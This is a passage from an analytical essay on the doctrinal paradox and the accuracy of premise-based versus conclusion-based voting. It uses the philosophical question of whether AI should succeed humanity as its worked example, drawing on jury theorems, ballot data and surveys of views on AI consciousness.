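| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 | 11% | 71% | over 99% |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11 | 12% | 58% | 74% |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9 | 12% | 42% | 26% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13% | 16% | under 1% |

In the second row, a voter has a 55 per cent chance of accepting each premise and a 30 per cent chance of accepting both. In a small group, chance will often leave one of the premises without a majority. In a large group, the actual shares come close to 55, 55 and 30 per cent, so the majorities on the premises and the conclusion diverge. The share who accept both is just under one half in the third row and just over it in the fourth, a difference of only two points. As the electorate grows, the chance of divergence rises towards certainty in the third row and falls towards zero in the fourth.

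With three premises, an even smaller difference can decide whether the majorities on the premises and the conclusion diverge. There are eight possible sets of judgments. If 12.6 per cent of voters tend to accept all three premises, 12.4 per cent tend to reject all three and each of the other six sets has 12.5 per cent, divergence is practically certain in a large enough electorate, but swapping the 12.6 and the 12.4 makes it practically certain not to occur.

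In a national referendum, then, whether the majorities diverge depends almost entirely on how opinion divides among the eight sets, which List's model takes as given, rather than on luck. List concludes, partly from an assumption about how often voters judge the premises correctly, that the paradox may be quite likely in practice. But List also notes that the paradox becomes far less likely if a voter's judgment on one premise depends strongly on their judgment on another.

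Treating all voters as alike is another weakness, since a machine-learning engineer and a bishop are unlikely to have the same chance of accepting C. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) drops that assumption. In its model, each voter has their own probabilities, which an imaginary adversary chooses from a permitted range to make the paradox as likely, or as unlikely, as possible. Voters' underlying leanings can therefore be related in any way, and only the random noise around them is independent.

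Liu and Xia prove that, as the number of voters *n* grows, the probability of a paradox must do one of four things: equal zero, shrink exponentially, shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, or stay above some fixed level. The 1/√*n* case requires a conclusion that depends on a single premise, so it can't occur under the conjunctive rule. The probability also can't be zero for an odd group of three or more, because the three-voter table is a counterexample. So for a large electorate voting on succession, the worst-case probability of a paradox is either negligible or above a fixed level that doesn't shrink as more people vote.

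Whether the risk disappears or is permanent depends on the permitted range. In one of their two-premise examples, every voter has either a 64 or a 70 per cent chance of accepting both premises, and the risk soon disappears. In another, some voters are equally likely to accept both premises, only the first, only the second or neither, while for others the chances are 32, 32, 32 and 4 per cent respectively. There the risk never disappears, whatever the mixture of voters. The theorem covers any number of premises and any connection rule, including the compensatory rule. It does not give the size of a permanent risk, which could be 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

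### When voters stand in a line

Majorities on the premises and the conclusion cannot diverge if voters' opinions show what List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls unidimensional alignment. This means that the voters can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, including the conclusion, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The dividing point can differ from one proposition to the next.

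| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| G | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| N | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Succession | yes | yes | no | no | no |

A majority grouped at one end of the line contains more than half the voters, so it always includes the middle voter. Here that is Voter 3, who accepts C and G but rejects N and succession. The majorities accept and reject the same propositions, so the group's judgments are consistent because Voter 3's are.

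The three voters in the original example cannot form such a line. Each voter rejects a different premise and accepts the rest, so whoever stands in the middle rejects a premise that the voters on both sides accept.

Alignment guarantees that the two procedures agree, but they can also agree without it. If four people who accept all three premises join those three voters, succession wins the direct vote by four to three and each premise passes by six to one. The seven voters are still not aligned, because each premise's only opponent would have to stand at an end of the line, and there are three such opponents but only two ends.

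List suggests that alignment could arise if people agreed on what divides them, such as a scale from liberal to conservative, and each proposition had a threshold somewhere on that scale. For succession, a shared scale would not be enough. Suppose five people all accept N and are ordered from most to least ready to see minds in machines. The first three accept C. But people who readily imagine a machine's mind may also readily imagine it suffering, so suppose only the last three accept G. C and G each pass by three to two, but only the middle person accepts both, so succession loses the direct vote by four to one. Each premise has a threshold on the scale, but succession does not, because its only supporter has opponents on both sides. To prevent this divergence, the scale would have to order people in the same direction on C, G and N. Then everyone who accepts the least popular premise also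 accepts the others, and joint support reaches its upper bound.

Thinkers in the debate about extinction do not seem to fit such a scale. Faggella's argument for a worthy successor needs all three premises. A pessimist in the tradition of Schopenhauer would probably accept C and N but expect a conscious AI to suffer, and so reject G. Someone who thinks humans are valuable to themselves could grant C and G but reject N. Someone who sees nothing bad in a voluntary extinction might doubt only that machines could be conscious. The last three each reject a different premise, as the voters in the original table do. But philosophers may hold unusual combinations of views, and the general public might divide more simply into people who welcome advanced AI and people who don't.

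### Real votes

Officials usually publish only the total for each ballot question, so nobody learns how individual voters combined their answers. The Californian ballot of November 1990 is a rare exception. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, analyses the ballots of 1,672,793 people in Los Angeles County, including their votes on three environmental measures. One would have restricted logging and paid for redwood forests, another would have funded water projects, and the third would have funded parks and wildlife.

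In the county, the forest and parks measures won and the water measure narrowly lost. Only 99,176 voters, or 5.9 per cent, chose that combination. The groups that voted yes on all three measures (430,807) and no on all three (422,916) were each more than four times as large. The combination did not win across California, because the parks measure failed with 47.08 per cent, according to the official summary of the *California Park, Recreation, and Wildlife Enhancement Act of 1990* (1990).

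Nobody voted on a conclusion that depended on the three measures, so this was not a full divergence. List points out that it would have been one if another decision had required exactly that combination, or if a separate vote on the combination had failed, as it presumably would have.

The ballots also show that opinions can be closely related without producing a joint majority. Of the 1,379,116 people who voted yes or no on all three measures, 51.4 per cent supported the forest measure, 48.8 per cent the water measure and 51.7 per cent the parks measure. If their answers had been independent, about 13 per cent would have supported all three. The actual figure was 31 per cent, so the answers were strongly related. Yet if the water measure had gained another 1.3 points, each measure would have had a majority among these voters, while at most a third of them would have supported all three.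 If the premises for succession passed narrowly, the conclusion could easily lack a majority in the same way, even in an electorate with clear pro-AI and anti-AI camps.

These voters could not be arranged along a line either. If they could, opinion on each of the three questions would change only once along it, so at most four of the eight possible combinations would occur. All eight occurred in Los Angeles County, and nearly 50,000 voters chose the rarest. With more questions, the winning combination may have no supporters. Brams (1995), in *Approval Voting on Bills and Propositions*, reports that no voter in the county chose the winning side on all 28 of that year's statewide propositions, which is not very surprising given the 268 million possible combinations.

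Opinions can also be related in a way that makes joint support lower than it would be if they were independent. In another paper, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker look at two votes in the US House of Representatives in 1993, on the budget and on the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Both passed, but only 18 per cent of members voted for both, compared with about 27 per cent if the votes had been independent. The budget won the support of 84 per cent of Democrats and no Republicans, while NAFTA won 40 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans. Party loyalty influenced both votes, but in opposite directions. A readiness to see minds in machines could similarly make people more likely to accept one of C and G and less likely to accept the other.

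A court case comes closer to a true divergence, because its outcome did depend on the separate issues. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a man convicted of murder should have a new trial because the jury had heard a confession that he said was coerced. The justices held by five votes to four that it was coerced. A different majority, also five to four, held that using a coerced confession can be a harmless error, which does not require a new trial. The justices then held by five votes to three that this error was not harmless. On those findings, he was entitled to a new trial.

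But only four justices reached that result from their own views on every issue. Antonin Scalia thought the confession was coerced but its use was harmless. Anthony Kennedy thought it was not coerced, but that its use was not harmless if it was. If Kennedy had voted on the outcome according to his own view of the confession, the conviction would have stood by five votes to four. Instead he accepted the majority's finding of coercion and voted for a new trial. No rule required him to do this, but it gave the court the same result as premise-based voting.

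These cases show that real people hold opinions that produce divergence. They cannot show how often divergence happens, because scholars chose them for being striking. Liu and Xia observe that a shortage of data has held back empirical work, because many obvious applications are rare, private and high-stakes decisions such as court cases.

### What surveys reveal about the premises

C is the premise with the best survey evidence. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults, chosen to represent the country, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They ran the survey in May 2024, before much recent progress in AI. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one perceives things and has feelings such as pleasure or pain, which is close to what C means by consciousness.

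Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a certain date. The median answers were as follows.

| | In 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% |

At least half of the adults who answered this question therefore put the probability for 2100 at 60 per cent or more. If people say yes to anything they think is more likely than not, a majority in both groups would say yes to a question about 2100, but might well not say yes to one about 2034.

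That majority would still not be a majority for C, because the question was whether any AI system with subjective experience would exist, and C is about the AI that takes humanity's place. The AI researchers in particular were less inclined to think that ability requires subjective experience. Most of the public thought that AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge or to write complex books, but there was no task on the list that most of the researchers thought required it. A researcher could therefore expect conscious AI by 2100 and still doubt that the most capable systems would be conscious.

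YouGov (2025) asked 3,516 US adults on 30 April 2025 how likely it was that "some artificial intelligence (AI) systems will eventually develop consciousness". This question is looser and has the same weakness, since it gives no date or definition. None of the six answers drew more than 28 per cent of respondents.

Evidence on G is much thinner. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether people should protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for the systems' own sake, and both groups were largely divided. Support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. These answers concern what humans owe to a conscious AI. Someone could think humans owe it a great deal because they expect it to suffer, while someone else could expect it to be very happy and feel no duty towards it.

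Support for N is even harder to infer from polls, because questions about extinction tend to concern its likelihood. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll of 1,128 adult US citizens, let respondents choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, ahead of climate change with 34 per cent and a pandemic with 26 per cent. Someone who fears nuclear war most may think that extinction would be the worst thing that could happen, or may hold an equivalence view and object only to the deaths.

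Whether the American public's majorities on the premises and the conclusion would diverge may well depend on N. If most people reject N, both procedures yield a verdict against succession. That seems the more likely result, at least if the ballot describes a violent extinction. Divergence is easier to imagine in a group where N could pass, such as the guests at Faggella's symposium, or in a vote on a scenario where people freely stop having children.

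The same survey by Dreksler and colleagues is weak evidence that attitudes to AI do not all lie on one scale. The public and the researchers made similar forecasts about whether AI will have subjective experience, but 41 per cent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, against 17 per cent of the researchers. This compares only the two groups, however. Within each group, the people who expect conscious AI may also be the ones who welcome it, and testing that would require comparing each person's answers.

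### What a joint survey would have to ask

To detect divergence, a survey would have to ask the same people about all three premises and the conclusion, and publish how many gave each of the eight possible combinations of answers on the premises. Four separate percentages would not show how each person's answers combined.

Respondents would all need to judge the same scenario, including what the AI is like, how humans die out and whether they consent. The researchers could describe a violent extinction to half the sample and a voluntary one to the other half, and analyse the halves separately. They would need to ask about G in a form that people who deny C can answer, such as "Suppose these AI systems were conscious. Would their lives go well?" They would also need to explain in the question about N that human extinction means the end of *Homo sapiens*, and ask whether it would be bad enough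 to rule succession out.

Researchers would also have to find out which rule people accept for getting from the premises to the conclusion. One way is to ask whether AI should succeed humanity if all three premises were true, and then to repeat the question three times with a different premise false each time. A person who accepts the conjunctive rule will answer yes to the first question and no to the other three. Without these questions, a gap between the premise votes and the direct vote might only reflect a condition people had in mind, such as consent, that the survey left out.

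Some respondents will be unsure, and they can accept every premise and still reject succession without making a mistake, so the researchers should ask for probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers. They also need a policy for "don't know" answers. If someone answers "don't know" on C, the conjunctive rule still settles their conclusion if they reject N, but not if they accept both N and G.

Question order could also affect the answers. People who have just said yes to three premises may feel bound to accept the conclusion, and people who have just rejected succession may look for a premise to deny. Researchers can measure this effect by asking half the sample about the conclusion first.

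The choice of sample needs as much care. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a nationally representative sample with one from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its members' attitudes to AI differed substantially from those in the representative sample. Even a good sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not show whether 49 or 51 per cent of an electorate accept all three premises.

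## Which procedure is more likely to give the right answer?

A survey that asked the same people about the premises and the conclusion could show that the two procedures give different answers, but not which answer is right. To compare their accuracy, we have to suppose that there is a right answer about succession and make assumptions about how often voters find it.

The supposition is easy to accept for C and G, but N is a moral claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), accuracy can be calculated only if some fact makes one answer correct independently of the vote. That fact need not be independent of human minds, since a standard that a society constructed before the vote would be enough. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that people who lose a vote often accept the decision as legitimate but still think it was mistaken, which makes sense only if being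 right is different from winning. The calculations below do not cover voters who reject N purely out of attachment to humanity.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The calculations start from a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that decides a single yes-or-no question by majority vote. A voter's competence is the probability that they judge the question correctly. The theorem assumes that:

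- the number of voters is odd;
- every voter has the same competence, which is above one half but short of certainty;
- whether one voter is right does not affect the chance that another is.

Under these assumptions, the majority in a group of three or more is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Each vote is like a toss of a coin slightly biased towards the truth. A few tosses may well come up mostly wrong, but over thousands of tosses the truth will almost certainly come up more than half the time.

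Let *n* now be the number of voters and *p* their competence. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is (*n* choose *k*) × *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where "*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. Adding this up for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n* gives *M*, the probability that the majority is right. With three voters and a competence of 0.6,

*M* = 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648.

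*M* is about 0.75 with 11 voters and about 0.98 with 101. If competence is below one half, larger groups are more often wrong than smaller ones.

Real voters are not equally competent or fully independent. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the theorem still holds under some departures from its assumptions, such as opinion leaders whose influence is not overwhelming. Errors that many voters share are a more serious problem, which we set aside for now.

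### From one question to several

Condorcet's theorem does not cover how to decide a question that depends on several others. To study that problem, Bovens and Rabinowicz imagine a university dean who will give a lecturer tenure only if the lecturer is good enough at both teaching and research. The dean can ask the department to vote on teaching and research separately, or on tenure directly.

The model keeps Condorcet's assumptions and adds some about the premises. Each premise has the same probability *q* of being true before anyone votes, and the truth of one does not affect the probability of the other. A voter is as likely to judge one premise correctly as the other, whichever of them are true. Being right about one premise does not make a voter more likely to be right about the other.

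Both premises are then true with probability *q*², exactly one is true with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and neither is true with probability (1 − *q*)².

Under the premise-based procedure, the group accepts the conclusion if both majorities say yes. When both premises are true, both majorities have to be right, which has probability *M*². When only one is true, the group wrongly accepts if the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which has probability *M*(1 − *M*). When neither is true, it wrongly accepts only if both majorities are wrong, with probability (1 − *M*)². The overall chance of a correct conclusion is therefore

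*q*²*M*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)[1 − *M*(1 − *M*)] + (1 − *q*)²[1 − (1 − *M*)²].

Under the conclusion-based procedure, the same reasoning applies first to each voter. A single voter reaches the correct conclusion with probability

- *p*² if both premises are true;
- 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) if exactly one is true;
- 1 − (1 − *p*)² if neither is true.

Substituting each of these numbers for *p* in Condorcet's formula gives the chance that a majority is right in that situation. The overall chance is the average of the three results, weighted by how likely each situation is.

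The two procedures use the same steps in a different order. In a premise vote, the majority corrects individual errors about each premise before anyone combines the answers into a conclusion. In a direct vote, each voter first combines their own answers, errors included, so the majority can correct only the errors that remain in the voters' conclusions.

Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the premise-based procedure is more accurate for most values of *n*, *p* and *q*. The conclusion-based procedure tends to do better when there are few voters, their competence is low and the premises are unlikely to be true.

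### Succession at a competence of 0.6

The same method works for all three premises. Suppose, for illustration, that each voter has a competence of 0.6 on each of C, G and N.

Take a group of three voters, for which *M* is 0.648. If succession is right, so that all three premises are true, the premise-based procedure accepts it with probability

0.648³ ≈ 0.27.

In a direct vote, each voter accepts succession with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. At least two of the three voters do so with probability

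3 × 0.216² × 0.784 + 0.216³ ≈ 0.12.

If exactly one premise is false, succession is wrong. The premise-based procedure still accepts it if the majority is right about the two true premises and wrong about the false one:

0.648² × 0.352 ≈ 0.15.

Each voter in a direct vote makes the corresponding mistake with probability 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.144, and at least two of them do with probability

3 × 0.144² × 0.856 + 0.144³ ≈ 0.06.

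With 101 voters, *M* is 0.979, and the premise-based figures become 0.979³ ≈ 0.94 and 0.979² × 0.021 ≈ 0.02. A direct vote accepts succession only if at least 51 people do, and each has a 21.6 or 14.4 per cent chance of accepting it. Even at 21.6 per cent, the probability of such a majority is less than one in a billion.

| Chance of accepting succession | Premises, 3 voters | Direct, 3 voters | Premises, 101 voters | Direct, 101 voters |
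|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three premises true | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.94 | near 0 |
| Exactly one premise false | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 | near 0 |

Neither procedure works well with three voters. Even the premise-based procedure rejects succession nearly three times in four when succession is right. With 101 voters, the premise-based procedure usually gets the answer right in both rows, while the direct vote gives almost the same result whatever the facts are. If all the premises are true, about 61 of the 101 voters will typically accept each one, but only about 22 will accept all three.

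The premise-based procedure is more likely than the direct vote to accept succession in both rows, because under the conjunctive rule a premise vote accepts succession whenever a direct vote does. The premise vote is therefore at least as accurate when succession is right, and the direct vote is at least as accurate when succession is wrong. List points out that this agrees with Bernard Grofman's 1985 result that splitting a joint claim into separate votes helps a group to recognise true claims but not to reject false ones.

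### Getting the right answer by mistake

The direct vote's advantage when succession is wrong comes largely from luck. Suppose that AI would be conscious but miserable, and that extinction is not bad enough to rule succession out, so only G is false. A voter who believes that AI would not be conscious, but that a conscious AI would flourish, is wrong about both C and G, yet still correctly rejects succession.

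In this case, a voter wrongly accepts succession only if they are wrong about G and right about both C and N. The probability of that is 0.144, so a voter who is right about each premise only 60 per cent of the time is right about succession 85.6 per cent of the time. When all three premises are true, a voter can't reach the right answer by luck in this way, because a single mistake leads to the wrong answer.

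Premise votes can also reach the right answer by mistake, when majorities misjudge one premise and so reject a conclusion that is false for another reason. But Bovens and Rabinowicz show that direct votes do so more often. Direct voting's advantage is greatest when voters are few and error-prone, and when the conclusion is probably false, since a group can be right by mistake only if the conclusion is false. As the group grows, the premise vote makes fewer mistakes, and its greater ability to recognise a true conclusion matters more. These comparisons count lucky answers as right, though whether they should is a separate question.

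How much this matters depends on *q*. If each premise is as likely to be true as false, succession has a one-in-eight chance of being right. At a competence of 0.6, the overall chances of a correct conclusion are then as follows.

| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based | Always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | 81.8% | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| 11 voters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| 101 voters | 98.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

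With three voters, the direct vote is more likely to give the right answer than the premise vote. But a group that refused succession without voting would be right more often than with either procedure. The direct vote does well here mainly because its result is usually no, which is usually the right answer.

A higher *q* favours the premise vote, because it makes succession more likely to be right. At a competence of 0.6, the premise vote is more accurate if *q* is above about 0.70 with three voters, 0.56 with 11 voters, and 0.08 with 101 voters. So someone who thinks the premises are moderately likely could reasonably prefer a direct vote for a small committee and a premise vote for a large assembly.

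The original three-voter example shows why group size matters so much. Every premise passed by two votes to one. If each voter has a competence of 0.6, a yes vote multiplies the odds that a premise is true by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and a no vote divides them by 1.5. A premise that starts at even odds is therefore only 60 per cent likely to be true after a two-to-one vote. The probability that all three premises are true is 0.216, so the premise vote's approval of succession is probably wrong and the voters' unanimous refusal is probably right.

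If each premise passes by 61 votes to 40 in a group of 101, the 21 extra yes votes multiply the odds that it is true by 1.5 twenty-one times, to about 5,000 to one. All three premises are almost certainly true, even if only 22 people accept all three and succession loses the direct vote by a wide margin.

Averaging over every way the votes could fall gives a similar result. If each premise had an even chance of being true beforehand and the two procedures give different answers, the premise vote is right about a quarter of the time in a group of three and about 94 per cent of the time in a group of 101.

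### A result that seems to disagree

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, analysed essentially the same model with two premises and reached an apparently different verdict. They compared how often each procedure accepts a false conclusion and how often it rejects a true one, weighting the two error rates equally. By this measure, the premise-based procedure is better for every odd-sized group of three or more and every competence between one half and one.

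The same reasoning applies to three premises. Whenever the procedures give different results, each premise has majority support. Voters whose competence is above one half are more likely to produce this pattern if all the premises are true than if one is false. Premise-based voting therefore raises the chance of accepting succession more when succession is right than when one premise is false. With three voters and a competence of 0.6, the increases are 15 and 9 percentage points, respectively.

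Bovens and Rabinowicz, however, weight each situation by its probability. If succession is as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, the two calculations favour the same procedure. But if each of three premises has an even chance of being true, succession is seven times as likely to be wrong as right, so a small increase in the rate of wrongful acceptance can outweigh a larger increase in the rate of correct acceptance. Each premise would need a probability of about 0.79 for succession to have an even chance of being right, and at that level the premise vote is more accurate even with three voters.

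So whether a small group should vote on the premises depends partly on how plausible its members find succession before they vote, and they are likely to disagree about that. It also depends on whether one kind of error is worse than the other, though in the calculations here both count as equally bad.

### How competent voters have to be

Bovens and Rabinowicz left open what happens with more than two premises. List answered the question for large groups, still assuming that voters are independent and that each voter's judgments on different premises are independent.

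Suppose all *k* premises are true. A voter with competence *p* on each premise accepts them all with probability *p*ᵏ. In a large enough group, the share of voters who accept the conclusion will be very close to *p*ᵏ, so a majority will almost certainly accept it in a direct vote if *p* is above the *k*-th root of one half, and almost certainly reject it if *p* is below that.

| Number of premises | Competence needed in a large direct vote | Competence needed in a large premise vote |
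|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.871 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.5 |

If every premise is true, the competence voters need on each premise for a direct vote to be reliable approaches 100% as the number of premises grows. For a premise vote, any competence above one half is enough, because Condorcet's theorem applies to each premise separately. If at least one premise is false and competence is above one half, both procedures become practically certain to reject the conclusion as the group grows, but the direct vote does so faster.

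Competence just above the threshold does not help a direct vote much unless the group is very large. A voter with a competence of 0.8 accepts all three premises, when they are true, with probability 0.512. When succession is right, a direct vote would therefore accept it only about 60 per cent of the time in a group of 101 and about 78 per cent of the time in a group of 1,001. The premise-based procedure would almost certainly accept it in either group.

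The number of premises in these calculations is the number of questions that voters judge independently, which may differ from the number on the ballot. Suppose that voters answer G by making a forecast about AI and then applying a theory of well-being. If they have a competence of 0.6 on each part, and G is true only if both parts are favourable, they accept a true G with probability 0.36. Because this is below one half, a large majority would almost certainly reject a true G. A premise vote would then have to ask about the two parts separately to benefit from the jury theorem. Assuming a competence of 0.6 on G as a whole is therefore more generous than assuming it on each part.

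Premise voting also has an advantage in large groups when the connection rule is not conjunctive. *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* proves that, under Condorcet's assumptions, a large premise vote becomes practically certain to reach the right conclusion with these rules too, while a direct vote does so only if a further condition holds. If the majority is right about every premise, any correct rule will give the right conclusion.

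Under the compensatory rule, succession is right if extinction is not bad or if AI would be conscious and flourish. The direct vote can then go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose that extinction is bad and that AI would be conscious but miserable, so succession is wrong. A voter with a competence of 0.6 rejects it only if they recognise that extinction is bad, which has probability 0.6, and do not believe that AI would be both conscious and flourishing, which has probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. They therefore reject succession with probability 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.456, and a large direct vote would almost certainly choose it. A large group avoids this error only if its voters have a competence above about 0.65.

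### When a refusal tells us nothing

Under the conjunctive rule, if voters' competence is between 0.5 and 0.794, a large group that votes directly on succession will refuse it whether it is right or wrong. A correct refusal is therefore no evidence that the group can tell the difference.

If each premise begins with an even chance, succession has a 12.5 per cent chance of being right. After 101 voters with a competence of 0.6 refuse it directly, the chance is still 12.5 per cent, because they were practically certain to refuse it whether or not it was right. If the same people refuse it by voting on the premises, the chance falls to just under 1 per cent, because this procedure would have accepted succession 94 per cent of the time if it had been right.

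The problem is easy to miss because each voter looks competent at judging succession. Averaged over all possible situations, a voter with a competence of 0.6 on each premise reaches the correct conclusion about 80 per cent of the time. If we put 0.8 into Condorcet's formula, a group of 101 seems almost infallible. Its actual accuracy is 87.5 per cent, the same as always refusing, and adding voters does not improve it.

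Condorcet's formula fails here because the voters' average accuracy combines two very different levels. Each voter is right at least 85.6 per cent of the time when succession is wrong, but only 21.6 per cent of the time when succession is right. In the second case most voters are wrong together, so their errors lack the independence the formula requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem with very specific claims. Experts may easily recognise that the climate will warm but struggle to recognise that it will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees, even if that is true. Voters can easily fail to recognise a claim that needs three separate things to be true, because it is also specific.

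The count in a direct vote contains some useful information that is lost when only the majority's decision is announced. With 101 voters, the expected number who support succession is about 22 if it is right and about 15 if one premise is false. Succession clearly loses in both cases, but an observer who trusted the assumptions could learn something from the count.

List's results also help interpret divergence in a large group. If competence is between one half and the threshold, the two procedures almost certainly diverge when all the premises are true and almost never diverge otherwise. So if the procedures diverged in an electorate that met the assumptions, we should conclude that succession was probably right, even though most voters opposed it. This conclusion relies heavily on voters being independent and better than chance on every premise, and it would be unsafe to draw it from an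 actual electorate without evidence that its voters meet both conditions.

### If voters judge the conclusion better than the premises

The comparison so far assumes that voters derive their view of succession from their views on C, G and N. It changes if they can judge the conclusion more accurately than that reasoning would allow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which procedure is more accurate depends, roughly, on whether people are mainly competent on the premises or on the conclusion.

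Suppose that 101 voters can only guess at each premise, but each is 60 per cent likely to judge succession itself correctly, whether succession is right or wrong. A direct vote would be correct about 98 per cent of the time. A premise vote would accept succession one time in eight regardless of the facts. Opponents of succession might say that ordinary people are in a similar position, because they can see that replacing humanity would be wrong even if they cannot identify the faulty premise.

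This is more plausible when succession is wrong than when it is right. If N is false, people with sound moral judgment could know that succession is wrong without a view about machine consciousness. But to know that succession is right under the conjunctive rule, they would also have to be right about C, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge C reliably without some insight into whether AI would be conscious. Moral insight could therefore make a direct vote against succession better founded than the model implies, but it would help a group much less to recognise that succession is right.

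The thresholds also assume that people vote as they believe. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, prove that a large direct vote can almost always reach the right decision if all the voters want the correct outcome and vote strategically to achieve it. To offset the lean towards refusal in sincere direct voting, some would vote for succession despite doubting a premise. This works only if voters know a good deal about how the others are likely to vote.

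## Does it matter whether the right answer is reached for the right reasons?

The accuracy figures so far include correct answers reached by luck, such as a correct refusal based on a mistake about consciousness. A stricter standard counts only groups that are right for the right reasons, meaning they reach the correct conclusion and judge C, G and N correctly.

### Why premise votes do better by this standard

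A direct vote on succession produces no group answer about the premises, so we need to define when its result is right for the right reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz say it is when more than half the voters each judge every premise correctly. They prove for two premises that, by this measure, the premise-based procedure never does worse than the conclusion-based one, and the same reasoning works for three.

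Suppose more than half the voters are right about all of C, G and N. Those voters form a correct majority on each premise, so the premise vote gets all three right and the connection rule gives the correct conclusion. So whenever the direct vote is right for the right reasons, the premise vote is too.

The reverse does not hold. If all three premises are true in the original three-voter example, two of the three voters judge each premise correctly, so the premise vote is right about everything. But each voter is wrong about one premise, so nobody is right about all three, let alone a majority.

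This argument assumes nothing about the voters' competence or independence, which affect only the size of the premise vote's advantage. If *M* is again the chance that a majority judges one premise correctly, the premise vote is right about all three with probability *M*³. A single voter is right about all three with probability *p*³, so the direct vote's chance comes from replacing *p* with *p*³ in Condorcet's formula. Neither figure depends on which premises are true. With a competence of 0.6, and an even chance that each premise is true, the two standards compare as follows.

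| | Premise vote: right | Premise vote: right for the right reasons | Direct vote: right | Direct vote: right for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | 81.8% | 27% | 85.8% | 12% |
| 11 voters | 85.7% | 43% | 87.6% | 2% |
| 101 voters | 98.5% | 94% | 87.5% | near 0 |

Small groups get most of their right answers by luck under either procedure. In large groups, luck accounts for very few of the right answers from premise-based voting but almost all of those from conclusion-based voting.

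### A fairer rival

The scoring in the last column of the table is less favorable to direct voting than it appears. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, call the premise-based procedure "universally superior" at reaching the truth for the right reasons. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, think the comparison was unfair. Bovens and Rabinowicz compared the procedure with a modified direct vote, in which the group adopts a complete set of answers only if more than half the members hold exactly that set. When no set has a majority, the group is undecided, and Bovens and Rabinowicz counted every undecided case as a wrong answer.

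Three premises allow eight possible sets of answers, so undecided cases, in which no set has a majority, are common. Three voters with a competence of 0.6 all hold different sets about 62 per cent of the time, and 101 such voters practically never produce a majority for any one set. If a group of three instead adopts the set with the most supporters, with the lowest-numbered voter breaking ties, its chance of being right about all three premises rises from 12 to 23 per cent. The premise vote's chance is 27 per cent, so about three quarters of its lead came from how Bovens and Rabinowicz scored undecided cases.

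Hartmann and Sprenger then showed that the premise vote still does best among all unbiased procedures that turn the voters' consistent answers into one complete and consistent set for the group. A procedure is unbiased if, whenever every voter reverses their answer on a premise, the group's answer on that premise reverses too and its other answers stay the same. A rule that N needs a two-thirds majority is biased, because it rejects N when nine voters split five to four for N and still rejects N if they all change their minds.

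Their theorem assumes that

- the premises are logically independent of one another;
- every voter has the same competence on every premise, above one half, whether the premise is true or false;
- voters judge independently of one another, and judge each premise independently of the others.

Under these assumptions, no unbiased procedure is more likely than the premise-based procedure to get every premise right. The result holds for any odd number of voters and any connection rule that determines the conclusion from the premises, including the compensatory rule. Unlike Bovens and Rabinowicz, Hartmann and Sprenger do not need to assume that the premises are equally probable beforehand or that the truth of each is independent of the others.

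The proof compares two possible situations, such as one in which all three premises are true and one in which only G is false. Voters are as good at recognising a false premise as a true one, so any pattern of votes in the first situation is as probable as the same pattern with the votes on G reversed in the second. Reversing those votes also reverses an unbiased procedure's answer on G, so the procedure is equally likely to be completely right in either situation. The same holds for all eight situations, so its chance of being completely right does not depend on how probable each one was beforehand.

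Hartmann and Sprenger can then start from the easiest case, in which all eight situations are equally probable. The group then does best by picking the situation that its members' votes make most probable. Each additional yes vote raises the odds of a premise by the same factor, and votes on one premise give no information about another, so the most probable situation is the one that agrees with the majority on each premise, which is the one the premise-based procedure picks. Since the starting probabilities make no difference to any unbiased procedure, the premise-based procedure is also the best from every other starting point.

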